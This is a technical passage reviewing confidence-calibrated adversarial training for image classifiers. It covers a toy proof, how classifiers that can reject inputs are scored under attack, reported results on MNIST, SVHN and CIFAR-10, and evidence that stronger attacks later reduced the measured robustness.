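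The attacker can turn either point into the other. In the proof, these are the only two inputs that matter, so training only has to determine the output at each of them. When several targets fall on the same input, the cross-entropy is lowest if the network outputs their average, weighted by how often each occurs. This makes it possible to work out the result by hand. Take p₀ = 0.3 and a λ that reaches zero at the full budget, as it does in CCAT's power formula. With half-clean batches, the targets are as follows:

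| Method and input | Target from the clean point | Target from the moved point | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, x = 0 | label 2, weight 0.3 | label 1, weight 0.7 | label 1 at 0.70 |
| Adversarial training, x = ε | label 1, weight 0.7 | label 2, weight 0.3 | label 1 at 0.70 |
| CCAT, x = 0 | label 2, weight 0.3 | half each, weight 0.7 | label 2 at 0.65 |
| CCAT, x = ε | label 1, weight 0.7 | half each, weight 0.3 | label 1 at 0.85 |

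Adversarial training gives both points label 1 and is wrong on 30% of clean inputs. Training only on attacked points gives the same result. CCAT labels both points correctly because a uniform target adds equal weight to both labels, so the clean point determines which label gets more. At x = 0, label 2 gets 0.3 from the clean point and half of 0.7 from the moved one, for a total of 0.65.

For other values of λ at the full budget, the probability of the correct label at x = 0 is

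$$p_0 + (1-p_0)\,\frac{1-\lambda(\epsilon)}{2}$$

This is above one half when λ(ε) < p₀/(1 − p₀). The matching condition at x = ε is λ(ε) < (1 − p₀)/p₀. Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT makes no errors on clean inputs whenever both conditions hold. For p₀ = 0.3, λ(ε) has to be below 0.43.

These conditions are not quite sufficient, because the calculation assumes that the attack moves the points. CCAT's attack moves a point only if this raises the probability of the wrong label. If the network gives the same output at both points, moving does not raise that probability, so the perturbation is zero, λ is 1 and the attacked half keeps its full labels. The network can therefore avoid the uniform targets by ignoring its input and always outputting the class frequencies.

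With p₀ = 0.3 and λ(ε) = 0, mislabelling the rarer point gives a higher combined loss on the two halves than labelling both points correctly (1.22 instead of 1.07). With p₀ = 0.1, it gives a lower loss (0.65 instead of 0.89), so CCAT mislabels the rarer point just as adversarial training does. The proof fails in this case because it assumes the loss is continuous where the two outputs become equal, but the loss jumps there. With λ(ε) = 0, the proposition holds only if the rarer point has a probability of roughly 0.2 or more.

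### Accuracy without robustness

Stutz and colleagues write that CCAT achieves both accuracy and robustness in this problem, but the proposition covers only clean errors. With the same numbers, if the attacker moves the point at 0 to ε, the CCAT network gives it label 1 with confidence 0.85, although the correct label is 2. The clean point at 0 has confidence of only 0.65, so any threshold high enough to reject the attack also rejects that clean point.

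| Threshold τ | Clean x = 0 | Clean x = ε | 0 moved to ε | ε moved to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.65 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Above 0.65, up to 0.85 | rejected | correct | wrong | rejected |
| Above 0.85 | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |

With a low threshold, both attacks succeed. With a threshold between 0.65 and 0.85, the CCAT network correctly labels the clean point at ε, which makes up 70% of the data, and rejects the attacked version. The adversarially trained network always predicts 1, so it also gets 70% right under attack, without rejecting anything. CCAT can match this robustness here only by rejecting the clean point at 0, which gives up the accuracy it had gained.

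No other method could do better. The attack makes each point identical to a genuine input of the other class, so any classifier that accepts and correctly labels both clean points must mislabel both attacked ones. It isn't clear that an attacked input should keep its old label, since the attack turns one class into the other. The attack budget in this example is too large for the data.

### Do images of different classes come that close?

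In the standard datasets they don't, going by the distances that Yang and colleagues measured:

| Dataset | CCAT's training budget | Closest training images with different labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.737 | 2.5 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 0.094 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.212 | 7.1 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, which were extremely noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels. Proposition 1 applies only when the ratio is 1 or less. Stutz and colleagues also describe a milder conflict, in which the balls around two images overlap but neither ball contains the other image. This can happen only when the ratio is below 2. Neither conflict occurs between training images at these budgets.

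Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are this far apart, a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust. Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest example. If the closest examples of different classes are 0.212 apart, this classifier tolerates any change of up to 0.106, over three times the CIFAR-10 budget. They acknowledge that uncollected images could include closer pairs, but such pairs must be rare, since test images were also well separated from training images of other classes. They attribute adversarial training's loss of accuracy to the training methods, which left large gaps between accuracy on training images and on new ones.

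Proposition 1 therefore can't explain why CCAT had a lower clean error than adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A likelier explanation is that CCAT gives the network an easier task. The network is allowed to be undecided in most of the ball, so it can rely on features that help with clean images even if an attacker could easily change them.

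## How is a classifier that can refuse to answer scored under attack?

The usual score for a defense is its robust error: the share of test images for which some allowed perturbation produces anything other than the correct label. Write f(x) for the most probable class and take N test images xₙ with correct labels yₙ:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\,[\,f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n\,]$$

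The square bracket is again 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so one successful perturbation is enough to count the image as an error.

This formula does not account for refusals. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, interpret it as counting every refusal as an error, which penalises a CCAT network for being unsure about perturbed inputs, as it was trained to be. Ignoring the confidence threshold and always taking the top class gives the 95.0% error on CIFAR-10 reported above. This is no better as a measure, because CCAT is meant to be used with the threshold.

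Leaving refusals unpenalized has the opposite problem, because a classifier that rejects every image never gives a wrong label and would get a perfect score. A sensible scoring method therefore has to limit or penalize rejections of clean images. Stutz and colleagues fix the share of clean images that the classifier must accept. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) counts each rejected clean image as an error.

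### Setting the threshold from clean images

Stutz and colleagues choose τ separately for each network, so that the network accepts at least 99% of the clean images it labels correctly. They hold out the last 1,000 test images for this and do not attack them. The procedure is short:

1. Run the network on the held-out images and discard those it mislabels.
2. Sort the rest by confidence, from lowest to highest.
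3. Skip the lowest 1% and set τ to the next confidence in the list.

If the network labels 950 held-out images correctly, it may reject nine of them, and τ is the tenth-lowest confidence among those 950. The calculation uses no attacked images, because a designer doesn't know which attacks will come, and a threshold tuned to one attack could fail against another. Choosing τ separately for each network also keeps the comparison fair when some networks are generally more confident than others.

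The 99% applies only to images the network classifies correctly. The network can reject any number of its mistakes, so its total rejection rate can be well above 1%. Chen and colleagues allowed each network to reject 5% of the correctly classified images on CIFAR-10. CCAT then rejected 9.1% of all clean test images, and an adversarially trained network rejected 13.0%.

The threshold τ also depends on very few images. If τ is the tenth-lowest of 950 confidences, it could reject between about 0.5% and 1.8% of correctly labelled images in a fresh sample because of sampling variation alone.

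### False positives, and the trouble with AUC

In the CCAT paper, a "positive" is an input that the classifier accepts. The true positive rate is the share of correctly classified clean images that it accepts, and τ is chosen to keep this at about 99%. A false positive is an adversarial example that the classifier misclassifies but accepts, so the false positive rate measures how often attacks succeed. In work on detecting attacks, a positive is often an input that the detector flags as an attack, so a false positive is a clean image rejected by mistake.

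Many papers on detection report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of either rate. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the classifier is more confident on a randomly chosen clean image than on a randomly chosen adversarial example, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

A deployed classifier has to run at one threshold, however, and AUC averages over all of them, including thresholds that reject half of the clean images. Two detectors can have the same AUC and behave very differently at the threshold that matters:

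- Detector A gives 90% of adversarial examples lower confidence than any clean image, and the other 10% higher confidence than any clean image.
- Detector B gives 90% of clean images higher confidence than any adversarial example, and the other 10% lower confidence than any adversarial example.

Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.90. At 99% acceptance, detector A lets through 10% of the attacks. Detector B's threshold has to fall among the least confident clean images, below every adversarial example, so it lets through all the attacks. This is the main reason to prefer the error at a fixed acceptance rate over AUC, as Stutz and colleagues do. Tramèr found the same problem in a survey of 14 published detectors. AUC alone gave no useful bound on the error under attack, so Tramèr focused on defenses that reported either that error or specific pairs of false positive and false negative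 rates.

### Two ways to count errors

Let c(x) be the confidence. Stutz and colleagues define the confidence-thresholded robust error as

$$\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\,[\,f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n \text{ and } c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau\,]}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\,[\,c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau\,]}$$

The numerator counts the images that an attacker can get accepted with a wrong label. These include clean images that the network already mislabels and accepts, because the perturbation can be zero. The denominator counts the images that can pass the threshold with any label, either clean or after an allowed perturbation. With τ = 0, every image passes, and the formula reduces to ordinary robust error.

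Tramèr and Chen and colleagues use a different measure, robust error with detection. Let g(x) be the output of the whole system, which is f(x) if the confidence is at least τ and the symbol ⊥ (a refusal) otherwise:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\,[\,g(x_n)\neq y_n \;\text{ or }\; g(x_n+\delta)\notin\{y_n,\bot\}\,]$$

An image counts as an error if the system mislabels or rejects its clean version, or if it accepts and mislabels some perturbed version. Many results are reported as robust accuracy with detection, which is 1 minus the error rate. Neither measure penalizes rejecting a perturbed image, however small the perturbation, though Chen and colleagues also propose scores that do.

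The measures differ only on images that the system rejects when they are clean:

| Clean image | What an attacker can achieve | Confidence-thresholded robust error | Robust error with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, correct label | No accepted wrong label | Counted, no error | No error |
| Accepted, correct label | An accepted wrong label | Error | Error |
| Accepted, wrong label | Nothing further needed | Error | Error |
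| Rejected | No acceptance at all | Left out | Error |
| Rejected | Acceptance, but only with the correct label | Counted, no error | Error |
| Rejected | An accepted wrong label | Error | Error |

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 images. It rejects 20 of them both clean and under every perturbation, and an attacker can get a wrong label accepted on 300 others. The confidence-thresholded robust error leaves out the 20, so it is 300/980, or 30.6%. Robust error with detection counts the 20 as errors, so it is 320/1,000, or 32.0%.

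Robust error with detection is never lower than confidence-thresholded robust error, and the gap grows with the number of clean images that the classifier rejects. Suppose a classifier rejects 900 of 1,000 images whatever the attacker does, and no attack can fool it on the other 100. Its confidence-thresholded robust error is 0%, while its robust error with detection is 90%. Confidence-thresholded robust error is therefore informative only alongside a fixed acceptance rate, so Stutz and colleagues set τ before computing it. Robust error with detection can be compared across thresholds because it counts rejected clean images as errors.

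*GAT*, a 2019 paper on a detector-based defense, instead divides the number of perturbed images that are both mislabelled and accepted by the number of all perturbed images. On the toy test set this gives 300/1,000, or 30.0%. A classifier that rejects everything would score 0%, so this number needs to be reported with the accuracy on clean images.

### From detection rates to an error

Tramèr also needed to convert published detection rates into robust error with detection. This error is at most the sum of the share of clean images the detector rejects, the share of adversarial examples it accepts, and the ordinary test error.

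Suppose that the network labels 950 of the 1,000 clean images in the toy test set correctly, and that the 20 it always rejects are 9 correctly labelled images and 11 mislabelled ones. It then accepts 941 of the 950 correctly labelled images, just over 99%. The other 39 mislabelled images pass the threshold and are among the 300 errors, so the attacker caused the other 261. If the attack found a wrong label, at any confidence, for each of the 950 images, the false positive rate is 261/950, or 27.5%.

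The bound is then 2.0% + 27.5% + 5.0% = 34.5%, compared with the exact value of 32.0%. It is too high both because it counts the 11 rejected mislabelled images twice and because the 27.5% is a share of 950 images instead of 1,000. The bound adds both kinds of detection error, so it is the same whichever one a paper calls a "false positive".

### The worst case for each image

Nobody can compute the maximum in either formula exactly, so evaluators run several attacks, each from several starting points, and combine the results. One way is to compute an error for each attack and report the highest. Stutz and colleagues instead combine the attacks for each test image. They take the most confident wrong label across all attacks and restarts and compare its confidence with τ, so the image counts as an error if any attempt succeeds.

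*New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which added this practice to a software library under the name "attack bundling", gives an extreme example. Each of ten attacks fools the network on a different one of ten images. Every attack has an error of 10%, so the highest single-attack error is also 10%. But an attacker who can choose the attack for each image fools the network on all ten, an error of 100%.

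Real attacks overlap far more than that. Chen and colleagues tested their own defense on SVHN, and its robust error with detection was 35.8% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, 42.5% under an attack that seeks confident wrong labels, and 43.3% under one they designed around the defense's rejection rule. Combining all three image by image gave 44.2%, only 0.9 points above the best single attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defenses, says the gap is often this small but recommends scoring per image anyway. Per-image scoring also avoids stalemates in which two defenses each look better against a different attack.

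"Worst case" here refers to the choice of attack, and the score is still an average over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) criticises standard evaluations for this, because a robust accuracy of 90% does not measure how vulnerable the easiest images to attack are. In the toy test set, a tiny change might be enough to attack some of the 300 vulnerable images successfully, while others might require the whole budget. Both error measures count these images equally.

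### Measured error is a lower bound

A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a better search might still succeed. The error measured by running attacks is therefore a lower bound on the true error for those test images, and the corresponding robust accuracy is an upper bound. For one network tested by Chen and colleagues, AutoAttack alone gave an error of 35.8%, but further attacks showed that the error is at least 44.2%.

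Confidence-thresholded robust error is a small exception, because its denominator also depends on a search. An image that the classifier rejects when clean might pass with its correct label after some perturbation, and attacks that look for wrong labels are not designed to find that perturbation. If this were true of all 20 rejected images in the toy test set, the exact error would be 300/1,000, or 30.0%, slightly less than the measured 30.6%. A single missed attack can matter as much in the other direction, and missed attacks are a much bigger concern.

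The bound is for an attacker who knows everything about the defense. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same argument for language models and adds that weaker attackers, such as those who can't see gradients, should do no better than a strong adaptive attack. So a measured error can be lower than the error the best possible attacker would cause, yet higher than what a poorly informed attacker would cause.

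Lower bounds also make it harder to compare defenses. If one defense has a measured error of 30% and another 40%, the first may be more robust, or the attacks on it may have been weaker. A defense that makes gradients uninformative can get a low measured error without being robust, because attacks that rely on gradients miss errors that a better search would find.

### Why two papers' numbers may not match

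The acceptance rate is the first thing to check. Stutz and colleagues require 99% throughout, while Chen and colleagues require 99% on MNIST but only 95% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) lets the classifier reject more images that it labelled correctly, up to 10% of all clean samples. It also picks its threshold on the test set.

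A lower acceptance rate means a higher threshold, which stops more attacks and usually reduces the confidence-thresholded robust error. Robust error with detection can rise or fall. In the toy test set, moving from 99% to 95% acceptance would let the classifier reject 47 correctly labelled clean images instead of nine. Robust error with detection falls only if the higher threshold prevents more errors from attacks than it adds by rejecting clean images.

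Strong attacks take a lot of computation, so Stutz and colleagues attack only the first 1,000 test images, and Chen and colleagues do the same. A sample of that size gives an uncertainty of about three percentage points, twice the gap between the two measures in the toy example. Comparing methods on the same images removes some of this noise, but researchers need to check that the images really are the same. On SVHN, Chen and colleagues cut the test set from 26,032 images to 10,000 and used the last 1,000 of those to set the threshold τ. Anyone who uses the last 1,000 images of the full set will calibrate on different images and get a slightly different τ, even for an identical network.

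## What did the original experiments report?

Stutz and colleagues trained CCAT networks only on L∞ attacks, then tested them on attacks with larger L∞ budgets, attacks in other norms, and several kinds of change not defined by a norm. In most of these tests, CCAT's error after rejection was lower than adversarial training's, often much lower. The main exceptions were on CIFAR-10, where CCAT did worse on the attack used in training and failed almost completely when the attacker's budget doubled.

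### The networks and the attacks

Stutz and colleagues trained four versions of ResNet-20, a small network, on each of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. One version had normal training and one had CCAT with ρ = 10. The other two had adversarial training, one with half-clean batches and the other with attacked images only. Training ran for 100 passes through the data on MNIST and 200 on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

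Each of the four networks could reject inputs, using its own threshold set for 99% acceptance. On CIFAR-10, that threshold was 0.59 for normal training, 0.35 and 0.29 for the two kinds of adversarial training, and 0.40 for CCAT. Rejection barely helped adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it cut the half-clean version's error on the attack used in training (the "seen" attack) from 7.2% to 1.7%.

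The tests used these budgets:

| Dataset | Seen L∞ | Larger L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 | 18 | 15 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 2 | 24 | 10 |

For most norms, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks on each of the first 1,000 test images. Two use the network's gradients. PGD on the usual loss takes 200 steps from each of 50 random starts, and the confidence-maximising attack takes 1,000 steps from the clean image and from each of ten random starts. The other five are black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs. They include a version of PGD that estimates the gradient by sampling nearby points, a 5,000-step random search, and 5,000 purely random perturbations. Nearly all of the black-box attacks also search for confident wrong labels. Apart from the random perturbations, the researchers made 84 attempts on each image in the L∞ test.

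### Results on seen and unseen attacks

The table gives the confidence-thresholded robust error in percent, so lower is better.

| Dataset and training | Seen L∞ | Larger L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial (half clean) | 1.7 | 100.0 | 81.5 | 24.6 | 23.9 |
| MNIST, adversarial (all attacked) | 1.7 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 21.3 | 13.9 |
| MNIST, CCAT | 7.4 | 11.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 14.8 |
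| SVHN, adversarial (half clean) | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 73.6 |
| SVHN, adversarial (all attacked) | 48.3 | 87.1 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 89.4 |
| SVHN, CCAT | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 31.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (half clean) | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (all attacked) | 59.9 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 58.8 | 23.0 |

Normal training had an error of 100% or just below it in every column except L0, where it ranged from 83.7% to 92.3%.

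CCAT's results were best on SVHN. It had the lowest error in every column, including the one for the seen attack, and the gaps are far larger than the sampling error. Adversarial training gave almost no protection against L2 and L1 attacks at these budgets, and it had already lost much of its protection at smaller budgets. With an L2 budget of 0.5, a quarter of the one in the table, the half-clean version's error was 68.6%, compared with 20.0% for CCAT.

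On MNIST, CCAT did slightly worse than adversarial training on the seen attack but kept most of its robustness when the budget grew from 0.3 to 0.4, where adversarial training failed on every image. The L2 column also helps to explain why Mądry and colleagues had found their MNIST network fairly resistant to L2 changes, which was a result of using the wrong attack. PGD on the usual loss found errors on only 11.5% of images for the half-clean network, while the black-box attacks found them on about 80%. Adversarial training partly transferred to L1 and L0 attacks on MNIST, and with all images attacked it was about as good as CCAT on L0. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the large L∞ training budget is the reason.

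CCAT did much worse on CIFAR-10. On the seen attack, its error was 68.4%, compared with 62.7% and 59.9% for adversarial training. (The text of the paper gives 67.9% for CCAT, which also appears in the supplement.) This error includes mislabeled clean images, of which CCAT has fewer, so it understates CCAT's disadvantage against the attack. The false positive rate, which excludes those mistakes, was 59.9% for CCAT and 47.6% and 42.3% for adversarial training.

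Doubling the L∞ budget to 0.06 raised CCAT's error on CIFAR-10 to 92.4%. Adversarial training did about as badly, but CCAT's low confidence was supposed to extend past the training budget, and here it mostly didn't. CCAT again did worst of the three methods on false positive rate, at 83.9% compared with 78.6% and 72.7% for the other two.

The L2, L1 and L0 results on CIFAR-10 look much better, with errors between 23.0% and 58.8%, but the L2 figure is too low. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 0.03 gives an L2 length of only 1.66, so an L2 budget of 2 includes every change that the seen attack could make, and the true L2 error must be at least about 68%. By the same argument, the L2 error on SVHN must be at least about 39%, not the reported 29.0%. The L2 attacks were evidently too weak, although adversarial training still had an error of at least 98% under them.

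An attacker can use more than one norm. When Stutz and colleagues combined all the unseen attacks image by image, CCAT's error was 23.9% on MNIST, 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training's error was above 98% on all three. Without the larger L∞ attack, CCAT's combined error on CIFAR-10 fell to 77.6%, while adversarial training's stayed at about 99%. Including the larger attack therefore removes most of CCAT's advantage on CIFAR-10.

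Raising the threshold so that the networks only had to accept 95% of correctly classified clean images reduced CCAT's error on the seen attack only slightly, from 39.1% to 36.5% on SVHN and from 68.4% to 66.0% on CIFAR-10. The gains were larger on some unseen attacks, such as L0 on CIFAR-10, where the error fell from 23.0% to 11.1%. Stutz and colleagues considered rejecting more than 2% of correctly classified images excessive on these datasets.

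### Frames and noise images

Two further tests used attacks unlike the ones in training. In an adversarial frame, the attacker can set the pixels in a border around the image to any value but can't change the middle. The border is two pixels wide on MNIST (27% of the image) and three pixels wide on the colour datasets (34%).

The other test starts from an image of random noise and uses PGD to make the network as confident as possible in some class, within the training budget. Stutz and colleagues call the results distal adversarial examples because they are far from any real image. These images have no correct label, so the table shows the percentage that each network accepted. For frames, it shows the robust error, also in percent.

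| Training | Frames, MNIST | Frames, SVHN | Frames, CIFAR-10 | Noise accepted, MNIST | Noise accepted, SVHN | Noise accepted, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.7 | 78.7 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 87.1 | 83.3 |
| Adversarial (half clean) | 73.7 | 33.6 | 78.7 | 100.0 | 86.3 | 75.0 |
| Adversarial (all attacked) | 62.3 | 26.0 | 79.6 | 100.0 | 81.0 | 72.5 |
| CCAT | 0.2 | 3.7 | 66.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

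CCAT rejected every noise image on all three datasets. Hein and colleagues had trained on optimised noise to get low confidence on it, but CCAT's training included no such images, so its result is real generalisation. Stutz and colleagues conclude that low confidence extends to distant parts of the input space. The network may also have learned to be unsure about anything that looks noisy, which would explain the result regardless of distance.

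### Corrupted images

The tests on corrupted images support the second explanation. MNIST-C and CIFAR10-C add ordinary damage such as noise, blur, fog or compression to the two test sets, with no attacker. Stutz and colleagues measured each network's error on the corrupted images it accepted and averaged it over the kinds of corruption. On CIFAR10-C, the average was 8.5% for CCAT, 12.3% for normal training, and 16.2% and 19.6% for adversarial training. On MNIST-C, it was 5.7% for CCAT, 32.8% for normal training, and 12.6% and 17.6% for adversarial training.

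Four of the 19 kinds of corruption in CIFAR10-C are random noise. CCAT rejected at least 99.9% of the images with each of these four, and each noise type counts as 0% error in CCAT's average. The normally trained network accepted 96% of the images with Gaussian noise and classified 84% of those correctly. CCAT also rejected 69% of the images with glass blur.

Without these five corruptions, the averages for the remaining 14 are about 10.5% for CCAT and 10.0% for normal training. CCAT's lead over normal training on CIFAR10-C therefore comes entirely from images that it mostly refused to classify. Whether refusing them is good depends on the application, but the lead does not show that CCAT recognises corrupted photographs better. Its lead over adversarial training is more solid, partly because it makes fewer errors on clean images.

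### Errors on clean images

One of the two complaints about adversarial training was that it lowers accuracy on clean images, and CCAT did well on this measure. The table gives the error in percent on clean test images, first when the network has to classify every image and then, for CIFAR-10, after rejection.

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
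| Normal | 0.4 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Adversarial (half clean) | 0.5 | 3.4 | 16.6 | 15.5 |
| Adversarial (all attacked) | 0.5 | 5.9 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| CCAT | 0.3 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 6.7 |

Compared with normal training on CIFAR-10, half-clean adversarial training doubled the error, while CCAT raised it by 1.8 percentage points. On SVHN, CCAT had a lower error than normal training. These figures don't depend on the strength of any attack, so they are among the most dependable results in the paper.

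The exception is the 6.7% in the last column. The supplement repeatedly gives 8.7% for what appears to be the same network and threshold. The higher figure is more plausible, since CCAT networks with other values of ρ had errors between 8.0% and 9.4% after rejection. Stutz and colleagues write that CCAT's error after rejection is at or below that of normal training on every dataset. If the correct figure is 8.7%, this would be false on CIFAR-10, where normal training had 7.4%.

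### Comparison with other defenses

Stutz and colleagues also tested five defenses from other groups, using those groups' pretrained networks. Three are forms of adversarial training. The first is Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The second, TRADES, adds a penalty when the network's predictions on a clean image and its perturbed version differ. The third, multi-steepest descent (MSD), trains on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together.

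The last two are detectors that sit on top of a normally trained network and examine its internal activations. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's activations are from those typical of each class. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector looks at how an input's activations are spaced relative to those of its neighbours. The CIFAR-10 results, in percent, were as follows:

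| Defense | Clean error | Seen L∞ | Larger L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 10.1 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 13.0 | 45.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 42.3 |
| TRADES | 15.2 | 43.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 96.9 | 36.9 |
| MSD | 18.4 | 53.2 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 68.6 | 39.2 |
| LID detector | 6.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 70.6 | 89.4 | 47.0 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 6.4 | 94.1 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 97.6 | 49.8 |

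TRADES's error was 25 percentage points lower than CCAT's on the seen attack and was also lower at the larger L∞ budget. CCAT had the lowest measured error in the other three norms. Stutz and colleagues found it surprising that CCAT beat MSD on L2 and L1 attacks, because MSD trains on those attacks and CCAT doesn't.

That comparison depends on the budgets, however. MSD's training budgets on CIFAR-10 were 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, and the tests in the table used four times the L2 budget and twice the L1 budget. The two methods had similar errors until the attacks went well beyond what MSD had trained on. With an L2 budget of 1, the errors were 50.4% for CCAT and 52.0% for MSD, and with an L1 budget of 18 they were 55.4% for CCAT and 57.7% for MSD.

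On MNIST, the MSD network did badly even against attacks it had trained on. Its error on L∞ attacks at a budget of 0.3 was 34.3%, compared with 1.7% for both versions of ordinary adversarial training. Beating this network is therefore only weak evidence of how a method compares with training on several norms in general.

The detectors did poorly against nearly everything except noise images, of which they accepted at most 8.6%. The test partly favoured them, because Stutz and colleagues retrained the small classifier in each detector for every kind of attack. They used only the two PGD attacks, neither of which tries to fool the detector directly, so an attack designed to do that would probably have succeeded more often. The detectors' clean error is low because it is the error of the normally trained network underneath.

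The networks also differ greatly in size. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's had 4.3 million weights, MSD's 11.1 million, the detectors' 21.2 million and TRADES's 46.1 million. Stutz and colleagues suggest that TRADES may lead on the seen attack because its network is larger and was trained only on attacked images. Such choices can matter a lot in adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' larger network had an error of 45.1% on the seen attack, compared with 59.9% for the ResNet-20 trained only on attacked images. These experiments don't show how a CCAT network as large as Mądry and colleagues' would have done. The larger network was no better against L2 and L1 attacks, though, so the ResNet-20's small size probably doesn't explain why adversarial training failed there.

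All three datasets have tiny images and only ten classes each. CCAT's results were weakest on CIFAR-10, the only one with varied photographs of objects and animals, so there was little reason to expect the method to work as well on larger and more varied images. Stutz and colleagues published their code, so other researchers could attack CCAT themselves.

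## Did the reported robustness survive stronger attacks?

The reported robustness mostly survived on MNIST, but not on SVHN or CIFAR-10. In 2023, Chen and colleagues trained new CCAT networks and attacked them with a stronger L∞ search. The largest drop was on SVHN at twice the training budget, where the original results had looked promising but the new network withstood the combined attacks on only 5.5% of test images. The original paper's tables already contained several signs that its attacks were failing to find adversarial examples.

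### Why a defense needs attacks designed for it

A defense can look robust because the attacks used to test it don't suit it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten published detectors they tested, using attacks whose loss function took the detector into account. A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR. Seven depended on gradients that gave an attacker little useful information. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

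The closest precedent for CCAT is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested thirteen defenses and found all of them much less robust than reported. The designers of these defenses had generally tried adaptive attacks themselves, as Stutz and colleagues did with their confidence-maximising attack. An adaptive attack by a defense's own designers is therefore necessary, but not enough to establish that the defense is robust.

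Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes adversarial examples hard to find by following gradients, without removing them. It can happen unintentionally. CCAT's training penalizes the confident wrong labels that its own 40-step attack finds. A network can reduce that penalty by being unsure throughout the ε-ball, as intended, or by being confidently wrong only at points that a 40-step search rarely reaches. The training loss is equally low in both cases, so telling them apart requires a better search.

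### Warning signs in the original attacks

Stutz and colleagues tested how the error changed with the length and type of their confidence-maximising attack. The table gives the confidence-thresholded robust error on SVHN, in percent, at the perturbation budget used in training. Each row except the last is a single run.

| Attack | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps from the clean image | 38.4 | 4.0 |
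| 200 steps from the clean image | 46.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 steps from the clean image | 49.9 | 22.8 |
| 2,000 steps from the clean image | 50.1 | 23.3 |
| 2,000 steps from a random point | 51.8 | 5.2 |
| 300 steps from the clean image, no backtracking | 38.1 | 2.6 |
| All attacks combined | 56.0 | 39.1 |

About 2.6 points of every CCAT figure are mistakes on clean images, because the usual PGD attack gave the same 2.6% with a false positive rate of zero. The 40-step attack, which is as long as the one used in training, therefore succeeded on only 1.4% of images. Without backtracking, 300 steps found no adversarial examples, but with backtracking and 1,000 steps, the attack succeeded on about a fifth of the images. The shorter attacks had missed adversarial examples on MNIST too, where the error rose from 0.2% at 40 steps to 4.6% at 1,000.

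The error hardly changed between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, which shows that a run from the clean image had stopped making progress but not that the search had finished. Different starting points led to different results. In the main experiment, the best single run had an error of 23.6%, compared with 39.1% for all 84 attempts together. For adversarial training, the best single run had an error of 52.1%, compared with 56.0% for all attempts together.

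Nearly all of CCAT's increase in error came from the ten random starts of the confidence-maximising attack, and the other 73 attempts added almost nothing. No single random start had an error above 13.7%, but together they added about 15 points to the error from the run that began at the clean image. That is an average of 1.5 points per start, so more starts would probably have found more errors.

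Stutz and colleagues conclude from the gap that CCAT is harder to "crack" than adversarial training. This helps against attackers with little computing power. But it also weakens the evidence that CCAT is robust, because measured error is a lower bound on the true error, and if it keeps rising as attackers put in more effort, it is probably still far from the true value.

The black-box results were another sign that CCAT's gradients were a poor guide to its errors, because attacks that use gradients should do at least as well as black-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, at twice the perturbation budget used in training, the confidence-maximising attack found an error of 72.6% for CCAT, while the black-box attacks found 87.4%. For adversarial training with half-clean batches, the order was as expected, with 92.1% for the confidence-maximising attack and 87.1% for the black-box attacks. Stutz and colleagues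 included the black-box results in their total, so their headline error for CCAT in this case was already 92.4%.

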